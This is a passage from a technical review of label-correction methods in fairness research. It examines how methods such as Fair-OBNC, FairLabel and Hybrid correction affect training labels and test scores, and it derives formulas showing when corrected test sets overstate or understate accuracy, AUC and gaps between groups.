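Fair-OBNC performed poorly when the injected errors labelled fraud as honest rather than honest cases as fraud. The researchers relabelled 20% of the older group's frauds as honest, and 19.4% of that group's frauds were still mislabelled after correction. The method also changed the correct labels of 6.4% of the younger group's frauds. Removing fraud labels from the younger group narrows the gap between the two groups' shares of fraud labels just as well as restoring them in the older group. The reconstruction score was still 0.998, because fraud is so rare that these errors hardly affect the score.

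Models trained on Fair-OBNC's labels came much closer to demographic parity than models trained on the biased labels, though they detected a slightly smaller share of frauds. But a method that resampled the data without changing any labels achieved similar fairness. A fairer model is therefore not evidence that the labels it was trained on are more accurate.

The test conditions also suited the method. The researchers had shuffled the age column so that no other feature could reveal an applicant's age, and they had given both groups the same fraud rate before injecting errors. In real data, features such as income or address often reveal a person's group, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the sensitive attribute would not work there. If the true rates differ between groups, making the labels more equal can introduce new errors.

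### Flipping labels in one direction

*FAIRLABEL* (Sengamedu and Pham, 2023) trains a model only on the group that decision-makers favoured, then applies it to the disadvantaged group. If a person in the disadvantaged group has a negative label but the model predicts a positive one, the method changes the label to positive. It never changes a positive label to negative. The model isn't trained on the disadvantaged group's labels, so it can't learn even a consistent prejudice against that group from them.

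In an optional second step, a model trained only on the disadvantaged group checks the favoured group's positive labels and changes them to negative where it predicts a negative label. This step is meant to remove undeserved favourable decisions, but its model learns from the labels most affected by prejudice. If the first step missed many wrongful rejections, the second can hold the favoured group to the same harsh standard.

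To test FairLabel, Sengamedu and Pham generated data sets of 100,000 items with ten features and injected bias at a rate of 20%. They compared it with a simpler method that trained one model on both groups and then flipped the disadvantaged group's negative labels in the same way. FairLabel repaired 86.7% of the injected errors (its correct flip rate), compared with 71.9% for the simpler method, but it also changed slightly more labels that had been right.

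These results depend on two assumptions. The first is that the features predict the true label in the same way in both groups. This was true by design in the synthetic data whose construction the paper describes in detail, because group membership did not affect the labels until the researchers added the bias. In real data, a model trained on one group can be wrong about another for reasons unrelated to prejudice. The second assumption is that the user knows which group the labels disadvantage, which can be hard to determine, as the arrest records for drug offences and violent incidents show.

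Sengamedu and Pham also applied FairLabel to three public data sets, on income, credit risk and re-offending, where nobody knows which labels are wrong. They could therefore check only the disparate impact ratio, which is the disadvantaged group's rate of positive predictions divided by the favoured group's. This ratio improved on all three data sets. But users can set FairLabel's threshold for flipping labels to bring the ratio close to 1, and this can happen even if many of the flipped labels were correct before the change.

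## Do results on corrected test sets match results on the original labels?

The 2023 comparison of six methods by Oliveira e Silva and colleagues seems to be the only study that has scored the same models on corrected and original test sets for several correction methods. Its fairness measure was similar on both sets for all six. AUC was less reliable, and three methods made models look better than they were. But the study did not test whether correcting a test set is better than leaving it alone, and part of the fairness result would probably have been the same without correction.

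### Nine data sets with an invented prejudice

Fairness researchers tend to reuse a few data sets, and Legast and colleagues note that the three most popular (Adult, COMPAS and German Credit) have drawn serious criticism. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues instead used nine ordinary classification data sets from OpenML, a public repository. They arbitrarily chose which class would count as positive and which yes-or-no feature would mark the "protected group", which the injected bias would push towards positive labels. The table shows the makeup they reported for the data before they added any bias.

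| Data set | Items | Features | Share of items in protected group | Positive labels, protected group | Positive labels, everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ads | 1,377 | 1,558 | 76% | 34% | 33% |
| bank | 15,111 | 30 | 51% | 24% | 43% |
| biodeg | 1,055 | 41 | 15% | 5% | 39% |
| churn | 2,121 | 22 | 23% | 21% | 37% |
| credit | 653 | 43 | 31% | 47% | 45% |
| monks1 | 556 | 6 | 49% | 49% | 51% |
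| phishing | 11,055 | 30 | 66% | 59% | 49% |
| sick | 636 | 26 | 39% | 12% | 47% |
| vote | 312 | 14 | 52% | 54% | 63% |

They injected bias in two ways, each at a range of noise rates. Suppose two groups of 100 people each have 40 positive labels, and the noise rate is 25%. "Positive bias" assigns each member of the protected group a positive label with 25% probability. The 40 who already have one keep it, and about 15 of the other 60 wrongly get one, so the protected group now has about 55 positive labels while the other group still has 40. In the re-offending example, this would be a system that wrongly records some members of one group as re-offenders.

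"Balanced bias" does the same to the protected group but also gives each member of the other group a negative label with 25% probability. About 10 of the other group's 40 positive labels become negative, leaving about 30, compared with 55 in the protected group. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compare this to a hiring process that selects too many men and rejects too many women.

The noise rate therefore differs from the share of labels that are wrong. In this example, a noise rate of 25% makes 7.5% of all labels wrong under positive bias and 12.5% under balanced bias. The share also depends on the dataset. Based on the figures in the table, positive bias at a 20% noise rate would make about 10% of the labels wrong in the ads data but only 3% in biodeg, where the protected group is small.

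The same injected bias can also widen the gap between groups in one data set and narrow it in another. In six of the nine data sets, the protected group started with a smaller share of positive labels than everyone else. In the bank data, for instance, the shares were 24% and 43%. Positive bias at a rate of 25% would make them equal, so someone who saw only the biased labels would find no sign of prejudice.

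### Three models and three test sets

The researchers used logistic regression to train one model on the original labels, one on the biased labels and one on the corrected labels, then scored them on the test sets marked here. Logistic regression adds up weighted features and converts the total into a probability. A model predicted positive if that probability was at least 0.5.

| Model trained on | Biased test set | Original test set | Corrected test set |
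|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | | ✓ | |
| Biased labels | ✓ | ✓ | |
| Corrected labels | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ |

The biased test set represents a world in which the discrimination continues, so new labels are as biased as the old ones. The original test set represents a world in which the discrimination has ended since the training data were collected. The corrected test set represents the situation of an evaluator who wants to score a model against fair labels but has none.

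The same correction method always produced both the training and test labels. A model trained on labels from Polishing Labels, for example, was scored only on a test set that Polishing Labels had corrected. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues write that a more extensive study could use a different method, or a combination of methods, for the test set.

No model trained on biased labels was scored on a corrected test set. The study therefore provides no direct evidence on whether label correction works for an outside auditor who receives a finished model, suspects the labels are biased and corrects only the test data.

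### Scores on the corrected and original sets

The main comparison is between how each model trained on corrected labels scores on the corrected test set and how it scores on the original one.

| Correction method | AUC on the corrected set | Predictive equality difference on the corrected set |
|---|---|---|
| Polishing Labels | Tends to be too high | Very similar, but slightly too low at higher noise rates |
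| Self-Training Correction | Tends to be too high | Very similar, but slightly too low at higher noise rates |
| Bayesian Entropy | Tends to be too high | Very similar, but slightly too low at higher noise rates |
| OBNC | Slightly too low | Very similar |
| Hybrid | Similar | Very similar |
| Clustering-Based | Similar under positive bias only | Very similar |

Hybrid Label Noise Correction was the only method that gave an AUC similar to the one on the original labels under both kinds of bias. The clustering method's AUC did not match under balanced bias, and Oliveira e Silva and colleagues don't say whether it was too high or too low.

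When the noise rate is high, test sets corrected with Polishing Labels, Self-Training Correction or Bayesian Entropy overstate how well the model ranks people and understate how much it discriminates. An evaluator who used one of these methods to check whether a model was good enough to deploy would be more likely to approve a bad one.

It is hard to say how much these errors matter in practice, because the paper presents the results in charts and describes them with words such as "slight" and "very similar", without a table of values. Overstating AUC by 0.01 would rarely change a decision, while overstating it by 0.10 often would. The Python package *fair_lnc_evaluation*, publicly available on PyPI, implements the procedure, so other researchers could run it and publish the figures.

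The charts show fairness results only for predictive equality. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues report that their other fairness measures lead to the same conclusions. Demographic parity ignores labels, so its results were certain to match. Equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the labels, so separate results for them would have been more informative.

### Would the biased test set have done as well?

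A score on corrected labels can be close to the score on the original labels even if correction didn't help, because the score on the biased labels may have been just as close. The way the researchers injected positive bias lets readers work out what the predictive equality score would have been on the biased test set.

In the earlier example, the protected group has 100 people, of whom 60 are truly negative. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12 of those 60, an FPR of 20%. Positive bias at a rate of 25% relabels about 15 of the 60, chosen at random, as positive. The model flagged about 3 of those 15. That leaves 45 people with negative labels, of whom the model flags 9, so the FPR is still 20%. The other group's labels haven't changed, so its FPR hasn't either.

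The same holds for any model and any noise rate below 100%, apart from chance variation. Positive bias removes a random subset of true negatives from the FPR calculation and adds nobody, so the biased test set should give about the same predictive equality difference as the original. Since this measure needed no correction, the close match that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues found under positive bias shows only that the correction methods did little harm to it.

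Balanced bias is a harder test. Suppose the model has the same FPR of 20% in the other group and correctly flags 32 of its 40 true positives. The bias gives about 10 of those 40 a negative label, including 8 whom the model flagged. The group now has 70 negative labels, and the model flags 20 of those people, so the measured FPR is 29%. The biased labels therefore create a gap of about 9 percentage points between groups with the same true FPR. A correction method that removed this gap would have made the measurement more valid, so the similar results under balanced bias are more informative.

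Equal opportunity would have been a harder test under positive bias too. If the model flags 32 of the protected group's 40 actual positives, its TPR for that group is 80%. After the injection, 55 people in the group have positive labels and the model flags 35 of them, so the measured TPR drops to 64% while the other group's stays at 80%.

Positive bias also distorts AUC. Suppose the model treats both groups alike and has an AUC of 0.85 on the original labels. The biased set has 95 positive labels, 80 right and 15 wrong. Those 15 people are truly negative, and so is everyone labelled negative, so the model ranks one of the 15 above someone labelled negative only half the time. The AUC on the biased set is (80 × 0.85 + 15 × 0.5) / 95, or about 0.795, which is 0.055 too low. In this example, correction is worthwhile only if it leaves an error smaller than 0.055 in either direction.

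Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also used the biased test sets to test the models trained on corrected labels. For their own data, they therefore had the scores to check whether a model's score on the corrected test set or the biased one was closer to its score on the original. They did not report this comparison, and used the biased-test scores to compare the methods with one another.

### Using the scores to choose a method

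On the original test sets, Hybrid produced the models with the best combination of AUC and fairness. The clustering method reduced discrimination the most but lowered the AUC. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues point out that a poor model can score well on predictive equality. For example, a model that wrongly flags 40% of the innocent people in each group has no gap between groups. Polishing Labels and Self-Training Correction gave slightly better results than no correction, while Bayesian Entropy's models had a low AUC.

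OBNC's high reconstruction score did not lead to better models, and the score was also a poor guide to whether the test results were valid. OBNC restored more of the original labels than Hybrid, but Hybrid's corrected test sets gave AUCs closer to the original. The clustering method matched the original AUC under positive bias without a high reconstruction score. This may be partly because the researchers calculated the score on the training labels, and a method could do better or worse on the test labels.

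The methods' relative performance was much the same on the biased test sets as on the original ones. In these experiments, a developer who only wanted to choose a method for the training data could have used the biased test labels without correcting them. On the SchoolPerformance data, by contrast, scoring against biased guesses reversed the ranking of fairness methods. The type of error may explain the difference. People who guessed the pupils' grades made errors that followed a common prejudice, whereas Oliveira e Silva and colleagues flipped labels at random within each group. Random errors are less likely to change which of two models looks better.

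Corrected test sets could make it harder to choose between methods, because if each method corrects its own test set, the developer is comparing scores against different labels. In an invented example, the model trained with Hybrid has an AUC of 0.85 on both its corrected set and the original, while the model trained with Polishing Labels has 0.82 on the original but 0.88 on its own corrected set. Based on the corrected sets, the developer would choose Polishing Labels and get the worse model. Bayesian Entropy carries a similar risk, since its models ranked people poorly on the original labels and its corrected test sets overstated their AUC. Scoring every model on one shared test set would at least remove the differences between the sets, but Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not test this with corrected labels.

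### One type of model and simulated bias

The study used only logistic regression, and other types of model react differently to biased labels. Jackson, Groth and Harmouch (2025), in *Fault Lines*, trained 22 classifiers on 15 data sets with altered labels. They first flipped labels at random throughout each data set. Averaged over noise rates of 30% and 40%, accuracy fell only from 85.4% to 84.3% for Robust-GBDT, a model built from decision trees, but from 83.4% to 78.1% for a support vector machine, a simpler model.

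They then altered 30% of the labels in one subgroup of each data set, such as people in poverty in a data set on high blood pressure. This made only about 7% of all labels wrong, but it reduced the AUC of ResNet, a type of neural network, by an average of 4.4%. Transformer-based models, another type of neural network, seemed to be less affected by the bias than tree-based models, although this depended on careful tuning.

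Jackson and colleagues studied errors in training labels, not corrected test sets. Their results still matter here because a model's score on a corrected test set depends on which errors the model has learned. A flexible model might reproduce more of the errors that correction misses than logistic regression does, giving it a more inflated corrected score.

They also found that some models lost more accuracy under random noise when the data had many features, either in total or relative to the number of items. The nine OpenML data sets range from monks1, with 6 features, to ads, which has more features than items. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues describe their results for all nine together, so a method that works well on one kind of data and badly on another could look acceptable overall.

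Another limit, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues acknowledge, is the cut-off of 0.5. It affects every fairness measure in the study, though not AUC. In their later work on bank fraud, they flagged only the 1% of applications with the highest scores. With so few flags, the FPR is small in both groups, and a few wrong labels can change the ratio of the two rates. A close match at 0.5 is therefore weak evidence that results would also match for a fraud detector or any other system that flags few people.

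The simulated bias was also simpler than real prejudice. Within the protected group, people whose features clearly indicated a negative label were as likely to be wrongly labelled positive as borderline cases were. Correction methods find the clear-cut errors more easily because the label conflicts with the features. Legast and colleagues created bias by subtracting points from pupils' scores, so the pupils who wrongly failed were mostly those near the pass mark. Their labels would be plausible given their features, which would make the errors harder for a correction method to detect. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues caution that their data may not resemble real cases of discrimination, because they chose the sensitive attribute and the positive class arbitrarily. They recommend repeating the analysis with other cut-offs and on data sets made for fairness research.

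The comparison also assumes that the original labels are right. In biodeg, 5% of the protected group and 39% of everyone else had positive labels before the researchers changed any. This could be a real difference or an error in the data. If some original labels were wrong, the study would count correcting them as a mistake. Sulaiman and Roy (2025), in *GFLC*, cite an estimate that an average of 3.4% of labels are wrong in the test sets of ten widely used image, text and audio collections. A similar error rate in the OpenML data would make small differences between the corrected and original scores hard to interpret.

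The differences between the corrected and original scores may also be partly due to chance. The vote data have only 312 items, and the test set is a fraction of them, so relabelling a few items can noticeably change the AUC or the FPR. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues do not report significance tests for these differences.

### Later studies

No later study seems to have repeated the comparison. When Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Fair-OBNC in 2024, they corrected only the training data and scored every model on clean test labels. For every method, they averaged the results of 50 random combinations of settings instead of using biased data to pick the best version, because the version that scored best on biased labels might not be the best on clean ones.

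The 2024 results make the earlier findings about OBNC harder to generalize. OBNC restored the most labels in the 2023 paper, but in the 2024 results it did worse than no correction on the fraud data, where it changed too many labels. The 2023 paper does not report the value it used for K, the number of labels OBNC changes, so the slight understatement of AUC may be specific to that value. With a larger K, OBNC could produce a very different test set from the same data.

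Sulaiman and Roy developed another correction method and compared it with Fair-OBNC on the same fraud data. Their method links each item to others with similar features, and uses those links, a model's confidence and a reward for demographic parity to decide which labels to change. They note that biased labels can misrepresent a model's fairness during testing, but they designed the method to correct training labels.

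In 2026, Legast and colleagues compared biased test sets with fair ones but did not include label-corrected ones. They recommend training on biased data and testing on fair data. For the fair data, they suggest using data sets with both biased and fair labels, synthetic data, census records from periods with different levels of bias, or new data generated to make a test set fairer. They do not suggest correcting test labels, although massaging, one of the eight bias-reduction methods they applied, corrects training labels.

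## When does a corrected test set overstate accuracy, and when does it understate it?

In the 2023 comparison, three correction methods produced test sets that tended to overstate a model's AUC, while those produced by OBNC slightly understated it. A wrong label can lower a model's score by making a correct prediction count as an error, or raise it by making an incorrect prediction count as correct. The direction of the overall error depends on which happens more often.

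### The rule for two classes

Let a be the model's true accuracy, r the reconstruction score of the test labels, and e the share of all items that are shared errors. These three numbers determine how many items fall into each cell of the table.

| | Corrected label right | Corrected label wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | a + r − 1 + e | 1 − r − e |
| Model wrong | 1 − a − e | e |

The model is wrong on a share 1 − a of the items. Both the model and the label are wrong on a share e, so only the model is wrong on 1 − a − e. Likewise, only the label is wrong on 1 − r − e. Both are right on the remaining items.

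An evaluator counts a success whenever the prediction equals the corrected label. With two classes, this happens when both are right and also when both are wrong, because there is only one wrong answer to give. Adding those two cells gives

measured accuracy = a + r − 1 + 2e

The measured accuracy is higher than the true accuracy, a, exactly when 2e > 1 − r, meaning the model is wrong on more than half of the items whose corrected label is wrong. The two accuracies can differ by at most 1 − r, so the reconstruction score, r, limits the size of the error but doesn't determine whether the measured accuracy is too high or too low.

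Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 0.80 and the labels have a reconstruction score of 0.90. Suppose also that all model and label errors fall on a set of hard items, and that the two kinds of error are independent within that set. The errors overlap more when there are fewer hard items.

| Share of items that are hard | Model's error rate on them | Label error rate on them | Shared errors (e) | Measured accuracy |
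|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 0.02 | 0.74 |
| 40% | 50% | 25% | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| 25% | 80% | 40% | 0.08 | 0.86 |

The model and the reconstruction score are the same in every row, but the measured accuracy ranges from six points too low to six points too high. In the middle row it is exactly right, even though a tenth of the labels are wrong, because the model gains as much undeserved credit as it loses in deserved credit. Similar scores on the corrected and original labels therefore do not prove that the corrected labels are accurate.

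In the first worked example, e was 0 in the biased test set of 20 people and 0.10 in the corrected one. These are the lowest and highest values e can take when r is 0.90.

### Labels that err independently of the model

If the model and the labels err independently, e is simply (1 − a)(1 − r), and the formula becomes

measured accuracy = (2r − 1)a + (1 − r)

If a model's errors are unrelated to the label errors and most labels are right, the test set understates the accuracy of any model that is right more than half the time. To overstate it, the model would have to err on more than half of the mislabelled items. For a model with 80% accuracy, that is two and a half times its overall error rate of 20%. For a model with 95% accuracy, it is ten times the overall rate.

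*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) analyses the case where the labeller's error rate is known and the labeller and the classifier are statistically independent. Under these assumptions, an evaluator can calculate true accuracy from measured accuracy. For example, if measured accuracy is 0.74 and 10% of the labels are wrong, true accuracy is (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 = 0.80.

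The wrong labels still make the estimate less precise. Lam and Stork derived how many noisily labelled items are worth as much, on average, as one perfectly labelled item, and reported that the number can be surprisingly low at realistic error rates. In the example here, comparing sampling variances gives a ratio of about 1.9, so an evaluator would need roughly 1,900 items with 10% wrong labels to match the precision of 1,000 perfectly labelled ones. For a model with 95% accuracy, the ratio is about 4.

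Human labellers' errors might be nearly independent of the tested model's errors, although people and models often find the same items hard. Errors in corrected labels are less likely to be independent, because the correction algorithm uses the same features as the model and often the same biased labels. When the errors are correlated, collecting more items doesn't remove the resulting bias in measured accuracy.

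Lam and Stork also derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate for labellers who are not independent. Such bounds can be far apart. By the two-class formula, if the measured accuracy is 0.74 and 10% of the labels are wrong, the true accuracy could be anything from 0.64 to 0.84. The evaluator must know how many labels are wrong to calculate even this range.

### Models that are better than their labels

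Some models make fewer than half as many errors as their test labels contain. Such a model must be right on more than half of the mislabelled items, so with two classes its measured accuracy is certain to be too low.

*Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth* (Cormack and Kołcz, 2009) reports that the best spam filters misclassified fewer than 0.5% of messages in a carefully labelled collection, while people asked to sort messages got 3% to 7% wrong. If 6% of the labels were wrong, a filter with a true error rate of 0.5% would appear to have an error rate between 5.5% and 6.5%, and a filter with a true rate of 1% would appear to have one between 5% and 7%. Because these ranges overlap, an evaluator could easily rank the worse filter first.

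Cormack and Kołcz tested this on 80,476 emails from the 2005 Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). The organisers had labelled the emails carefully, and volunteers on the web had labelled them separately. Seventeen filters learned from one set of volunteer labels. The best filter's error rate was 6.76% against a second set of volunteer labels and 1.82% against the organisers' labels.

Even the organisers' labels appeared less accurate than that filter. When the filter's label for an email differed from the organisers' label, the second set of volunteer labels matched the filter's significantly more often. A filter can be more accurate than the labels it was trained on because random mistakes tend to cancel out over thousands of training examples. But Cormack and Kołcz defined the truth as what most volunteers would say, and the organisers may have had a slightly different idea of spam.

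They then combined the filters' outputs into one label per email, in effect building a corrected test set. Every filter's measured error rate was lower on these labels than on the organisers', and the best filter's fell to 0.85%. The formula allows two explanations. The combined labels could contain fewer errors, which raises r, or they could reproduce the filters' mistakes, which raises e. Cormack and Kołcz favour the first, but they concede there may be some "group think", since all the filters judge an email only by its text.

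The combined labels also changed how the filters ranked by AUC. The filter with the lowest error rate came first on the combined labels but only around the middle on the organisers' labels. Cormack and Kołcz trust the ranking from the combined labels because this filter did best by every other measure, but it had also helped to produce those labels.

### More than two classes

With three or more classes, the model and the label can both be wrong and still disagree. Let m be the share of shared errors in which they give the same wrong answer. Then

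measured accuracy = a + r − 1 + (1 + m)e

The test set overstates accuracy when the model is wrong on more than 1 / (1 + m) of the mislabelled items, where m is the share of those wrong answers that match the incorrect label. With two classes, m is 1 and the threshold is one half, as before. If the wrong answers never match the incorrect labels, m is 0 and the test set can't overstate accuracy.

Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the formula for purely random label errors, where each wrong class is equally likely. If R is the true error rate, η the share of wrong labels and c the number of classes, the measured error rate is

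R(1 − cη / (c − 1)) + η

With a true error rate of 20% and 10% of the labels wrong, the measured error rate is 26% for two classes and about 28% for ten. A perfect model's measured error rate would equal η, the fraction of wrong labels. Toner and Storkey illustrate this with eight web search images labelled as chihuahuas, four of which show muffins. A classifier that perfectly distinguishes the dogs from the muffins scores 50% against those labels.

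Real models give the same wrong answer much more often than chance would predict. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined the answers of 71 language models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. If m is 0.60, a score becomes too high once the model errs on 62.5% of the mislabelled items.

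Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key for the others, much as some correction methods replace labels with a model's predictions. Each key overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the one that supplied it and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. A stronger model loses credit whenever it answers correctly and the key is wrong. A weaker model loses credit this way less often, and it gains credit when it makes the same mistakes as the key. Scoring against such a key therefore makes the accuracy gap between weak and strong models look smaller than it is.

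The overstatement was especially large for models from the same company as the model that supplied the answer key. But Kim and colleagues found that the more accurate two models were, the more their errors coincided, even when their makers and designs differed. Improving accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to eliminate shared errors.

### The effect on AUC

AUC needs its own formula because it depends on pairs of items, whereas accuracy depends on whether each prediction matches its label. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues, 2015) derives one. For a corrected test set, let α be the share of items labelled positive that are truly negative, and β the share of items labelled negative that are truly positive. The formula assumes that, within each true class, label errors are independent of the model's score. For instance,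 a true negative with a high score must be just as likely to be labelled positive as one with a low score.

Suppose a model has a true AUC of 0.90, and the corrected labels have α = 0.10 and β = 0.15. An evaluator who draws one item labelled positive and one labelled negative will get one of the following pairs.

| True classes of the pair | Share of pairs | Chance that the item labelled positive has the higher score |
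|---|---|---|
| Both labels right | 0.765 | 0.90 |
| One label wrong, so both items belong to the same class | 0.220 | 0.50 |
| Both labels wrong | 0.015 | 0.10 |

Multiplying the last two columns and adding up the results gives a measured AUC of 0.80. In general,

measured AUC − 0.5 = (1 − α − β) × (true AUC − 0.5)

Random guessing achieves an AUC of 0.5, and label errors of this kind shrink the model's margin above that. In the example, the margin falls from 0.40 to 0.30, so it is multiplied by 0.75. The formula also gives the earlier result for "positive bias", where 15 of 95 positive labels were wrong and the AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.795.

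The shrinkage can be severe when positives are rare, even if nearly all labels are right. Suppose 100 of 10,000 account applications are fraudulent, and a correction method keeps every fraud label but also marks 99 honest applications as fraud. The reconstruction score is 0.99, but 99 of the 199 fraud labels are wrong, so α is about 0.50 and a true AUC of 0.95 would be measured as only about 0.73.

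Menon and colleagues point out that errors of this kind don't change which model has the highest AUC, because they shrink all differences in AUC between models by the same factor. This holds only if all the models are scored against the same labels. When each correction method produces its own test set, α and β differ between sets, and so does the factor.

If the condition holds and α and β add up to less than 1, a model that ranks better than chance can only look worse on the corrected labels than on the true ones. An AUC that is clearly too high therefore means that the label errors depended on the score. Among the 20 people, 2 of the 12 negative labels in the biased set were wrong, and so were 2 of the 12 positive labels in the corrected set. The formula gives an AUC of 0.825 for both sets, but the actual AUC was 0.85 on the biased set and 0.99 on the corrected set. The corrected set's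 AUC was so high because the two people wrongly marked as re-offenders had the highest scores of all those who had not re-offended.

### A likely explanation for the 2023 results

The three methods whose test sets tended to overstate AUC (Polishing Labels, Self-Training Correction and Bayesian Entropy) all replace labels with a classifier's predictions. That classifier learns from the same features as the tested model, so both are likely to be wrong about a person whose features are misleading. For example, a re-offender with only one prior arrest is likely to have a correct positive label changed to negative and also to get a low score from the tested model. The low score is an error, but it matches the new label and so raises the measured AUC.

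Oliveira e Silva and colleagues probably increased the overlap by correcting the training and test labels with the same method. If the method tended to make a particular mistake, the model could learn to make it too, and its answer would then match the test label and be scored as correct.

OBNC also replaces labels with predictions, but only for the K most suspicious items. If K was small, most of the wrong labels in its test sets would have been injected errors it had not corrected. Those errors were random within each group, so they nearly met the condition under which the AUC formula predicts that the measured AUC is too low. This would fit both the slight understatement in the study and the finding that models trained on OBNC's labels performed much like models trained on the biased ones.

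The results for the other two methods are harder to explain. Hybrid's AUC may have matched closely because requiring two algorithms to agree prevented some shared errors, or because leftover random errors lowered the AUC as much as shared errors raised it. The clustering method doesn't use a classifier, so its errors may have had less in common with those of the tested model, but that would not explain why its AUC matched under positive bias and not under balanced bias.

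All of this is inference, because Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did not report shared errors or test why the methods differed. With the original labels, researchers could check whether the true negatives that a method marked as positive had unusually high scores. They could also evaluate a model trained on the original labels on a test set corrected by Polishing Labels. If using the same correction method for training and test labels was part of the problem, that model's AUC should be less inflated than the AUC of a model trained on labels corrected by Polishing Labels.

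### Finding a labeller that makes different mistakes

An evaluator can try to reduce shared errors by correcting the test labels with different models from those that produced the training labels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) shows that using more models may help little. Nine language models labeled 1,000 items, and all nine were wrong on 51 of them, when independent errors would have led to fewer than one such item.

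The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The nine models were therefore worth only 2.18 independent votes under a standard formula, 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391). About half of the cases in which all nine were wrong came from overusing one label, "contradiction", which was correct for only 16.5% of the items. A majority vote like the one in Polishing Labels can remove mistakes that a few models make separately, but it keeps the mistakes that most of them share, which the tested model may well make too.

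Using a different type of model may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which choose among given options without writing text. The language models made nearly all of the same confident errors as one decision model. The cause is uncertain. Both types may have learned the same patterns in training or applied the instructions too literally. Disagreement among the human raters, whose labels were the standard, may also have contributed.

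In the November 2026 study of Laya, a second model disagreed with 37 of the 1,065 official test labels. Laya's accuracy was 86.9% on the official labels and about 85.9% on the second model's labels. The second figure is calculated from the results that *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need* gives for each part of the test set. Averaged over four training runs, Laya agreed with the official label on about 22 of the 37 contested items, with the second model on about 12, and with neither on about 3.

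If the second model is right about all 37 items, 22 of Laya's answers were wrongly marked correct under the official labels and 12 were wrongly marked incorrect. The official score would then be ten items, or about one percentage point, too high. If the official labels are right, 86.9% is correct. The highest possible figure is 88.0%, which assumes that Laya was right whenever it agreed with either label.

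These figures all assume that a label is right whenever the official labeller and the second model agree. On that assumption, the contested items account for only 11% of Laya's errors. But this comparison would miss any mistakes that both labellers made, and if Laya also made them, they would raise its score. The official labels have a similar problem. The language model that wrote the items also answered them without seeing the intended answers, and only items where the two answers matched stayed in the data. According to the study, this screening can't remove an error that the model makes both times.

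The disagreements hint that the second model shares Laya's confusions. On 33 of the contested items, the labellers had to choose among named options. The second model picked the wrong option that Laya most often confuses with the official answer on 18 of these items, compared with about 9 expected from random choice among the wrong options. The count was 16 when each item was left out of the data used to identify its most confusing option. It fell to 11 when all the contested items were left out, so the evidence is weak.

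## When do errors in corrected labels hide or create a gap between groups?

The accuracy formula pools everyone in the test set, while a fairness measure compares two groups. Wrong labels can shift each group's figure by a different amount, so corrected labels can show a gap when the model treats both groups alike, or almost none when it treats one group much worse.

### A gap that isn't there

An evaluator calculates a group's false positive rate (FPR) from the people whose corrected label is negative. Some of these people may really be positive, and q now stands for their share of the group's corrected negatives.

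Suppose a group has 100 corrected negatives and q is 0.20. The model has an FPR of 0.2 and a TPR of 0.8, so it flags 16 of the 80 true negatives and 16 of the 20 hidden positives. The evaluator counts all 32 as false positives and reports an FPR of 0.32. In general,

measured FPR = (1 − q) × FPR + q × TPR

The formula assumes that label errors and model errors are independent given the true label, so the model flags hidden positives as often as other truly positive cases. It treats the corrected negatives as a mixture of the two true classes. *Noise-tolerant fair classification* (2019) describes faulty labels the same way, and *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) earlier used such mixtures to relate error rates on contaminated data to the true error rates.

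Suppose the model treats a second group the same way, but that group has better labels, with a q of 0.05. The group's measured FPR is 0.95 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.23. The true predictive equality difference is zero, but the difference measured on the corrected test set is 0.09.

The measured FPR exceeds the true one by q × (TPR − FPR). This difference between TPR and FPR is larger for a more accurate model, so the same labels produce a larger false gap between groups. A model with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 in both groups would have a measured FPR gap of 0.135. An auditor comparing the two models on these labels would conclude that the more accurate one discriminates more.

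The false gap can appear even if the correction method makes the same mistake at the same rate in both groups. Suppose it leaves a quarter of the true positives in each group with a negative label. In a group of 1,000 people with 500 true positives, 125 of the 625 negative labels are wrong, so q is 0.20. In a group of 1,000 with 176 true positives, 44 of the 868 negative labels are wrong, so q is about 0.05. These are the values from the example, and the groups differ only in how common the positive class is.

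Similarly, if p is the share of a group's corrected positives that are truly negative, the measured true positive rate (TPR) is (1 − p) × TPR + p × FPR. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (Wang, Liu and Levy, 2020) gives an example in which these errors make unequal TPRs look equal. Group A's labels are all correct, and the model flags 100 of its 200 truly positive cases, a TPR of 50%. In group B, the model flags 200 of 300 truly positive cases, a TPR of 2/3, and no truly negative ones. But a quarter of group B's labels are wrong, including 75 of its 300 positive labels, so its measured TPR is 0.75 × 2/3, or 50%.

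In that example, the false equality was also harmful. A separate classifier for each group could have classified everyone correctly, giving both groups a TPR of 100%. But those classifiers would have failed a test for equal TPRs on the faulty labels. The single model that passed the test missed half of group A's actual positives and a third of group B's.

### A gap that disappears

A real gap between groups can disappear when the model and the correction method make the same mistakes. Suppose two groups each have 100 true negatives, and the model wrongly flags 10 people in the first group and 30 in the second. The corrected labels are right for the first group, but in the second, the correction method labels 20 of those 30 people positive, perhaps because it relies on the same misleading features as the model.

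Those 20 people are shared errors, so they no longer count as negatives. The second group has 80 corrected negatives, of whom the model flags 10, so its measured FPR is 0.125. The first group's is still 0.10, which makes the measured difference 0.025 when the true difference is 0.20.

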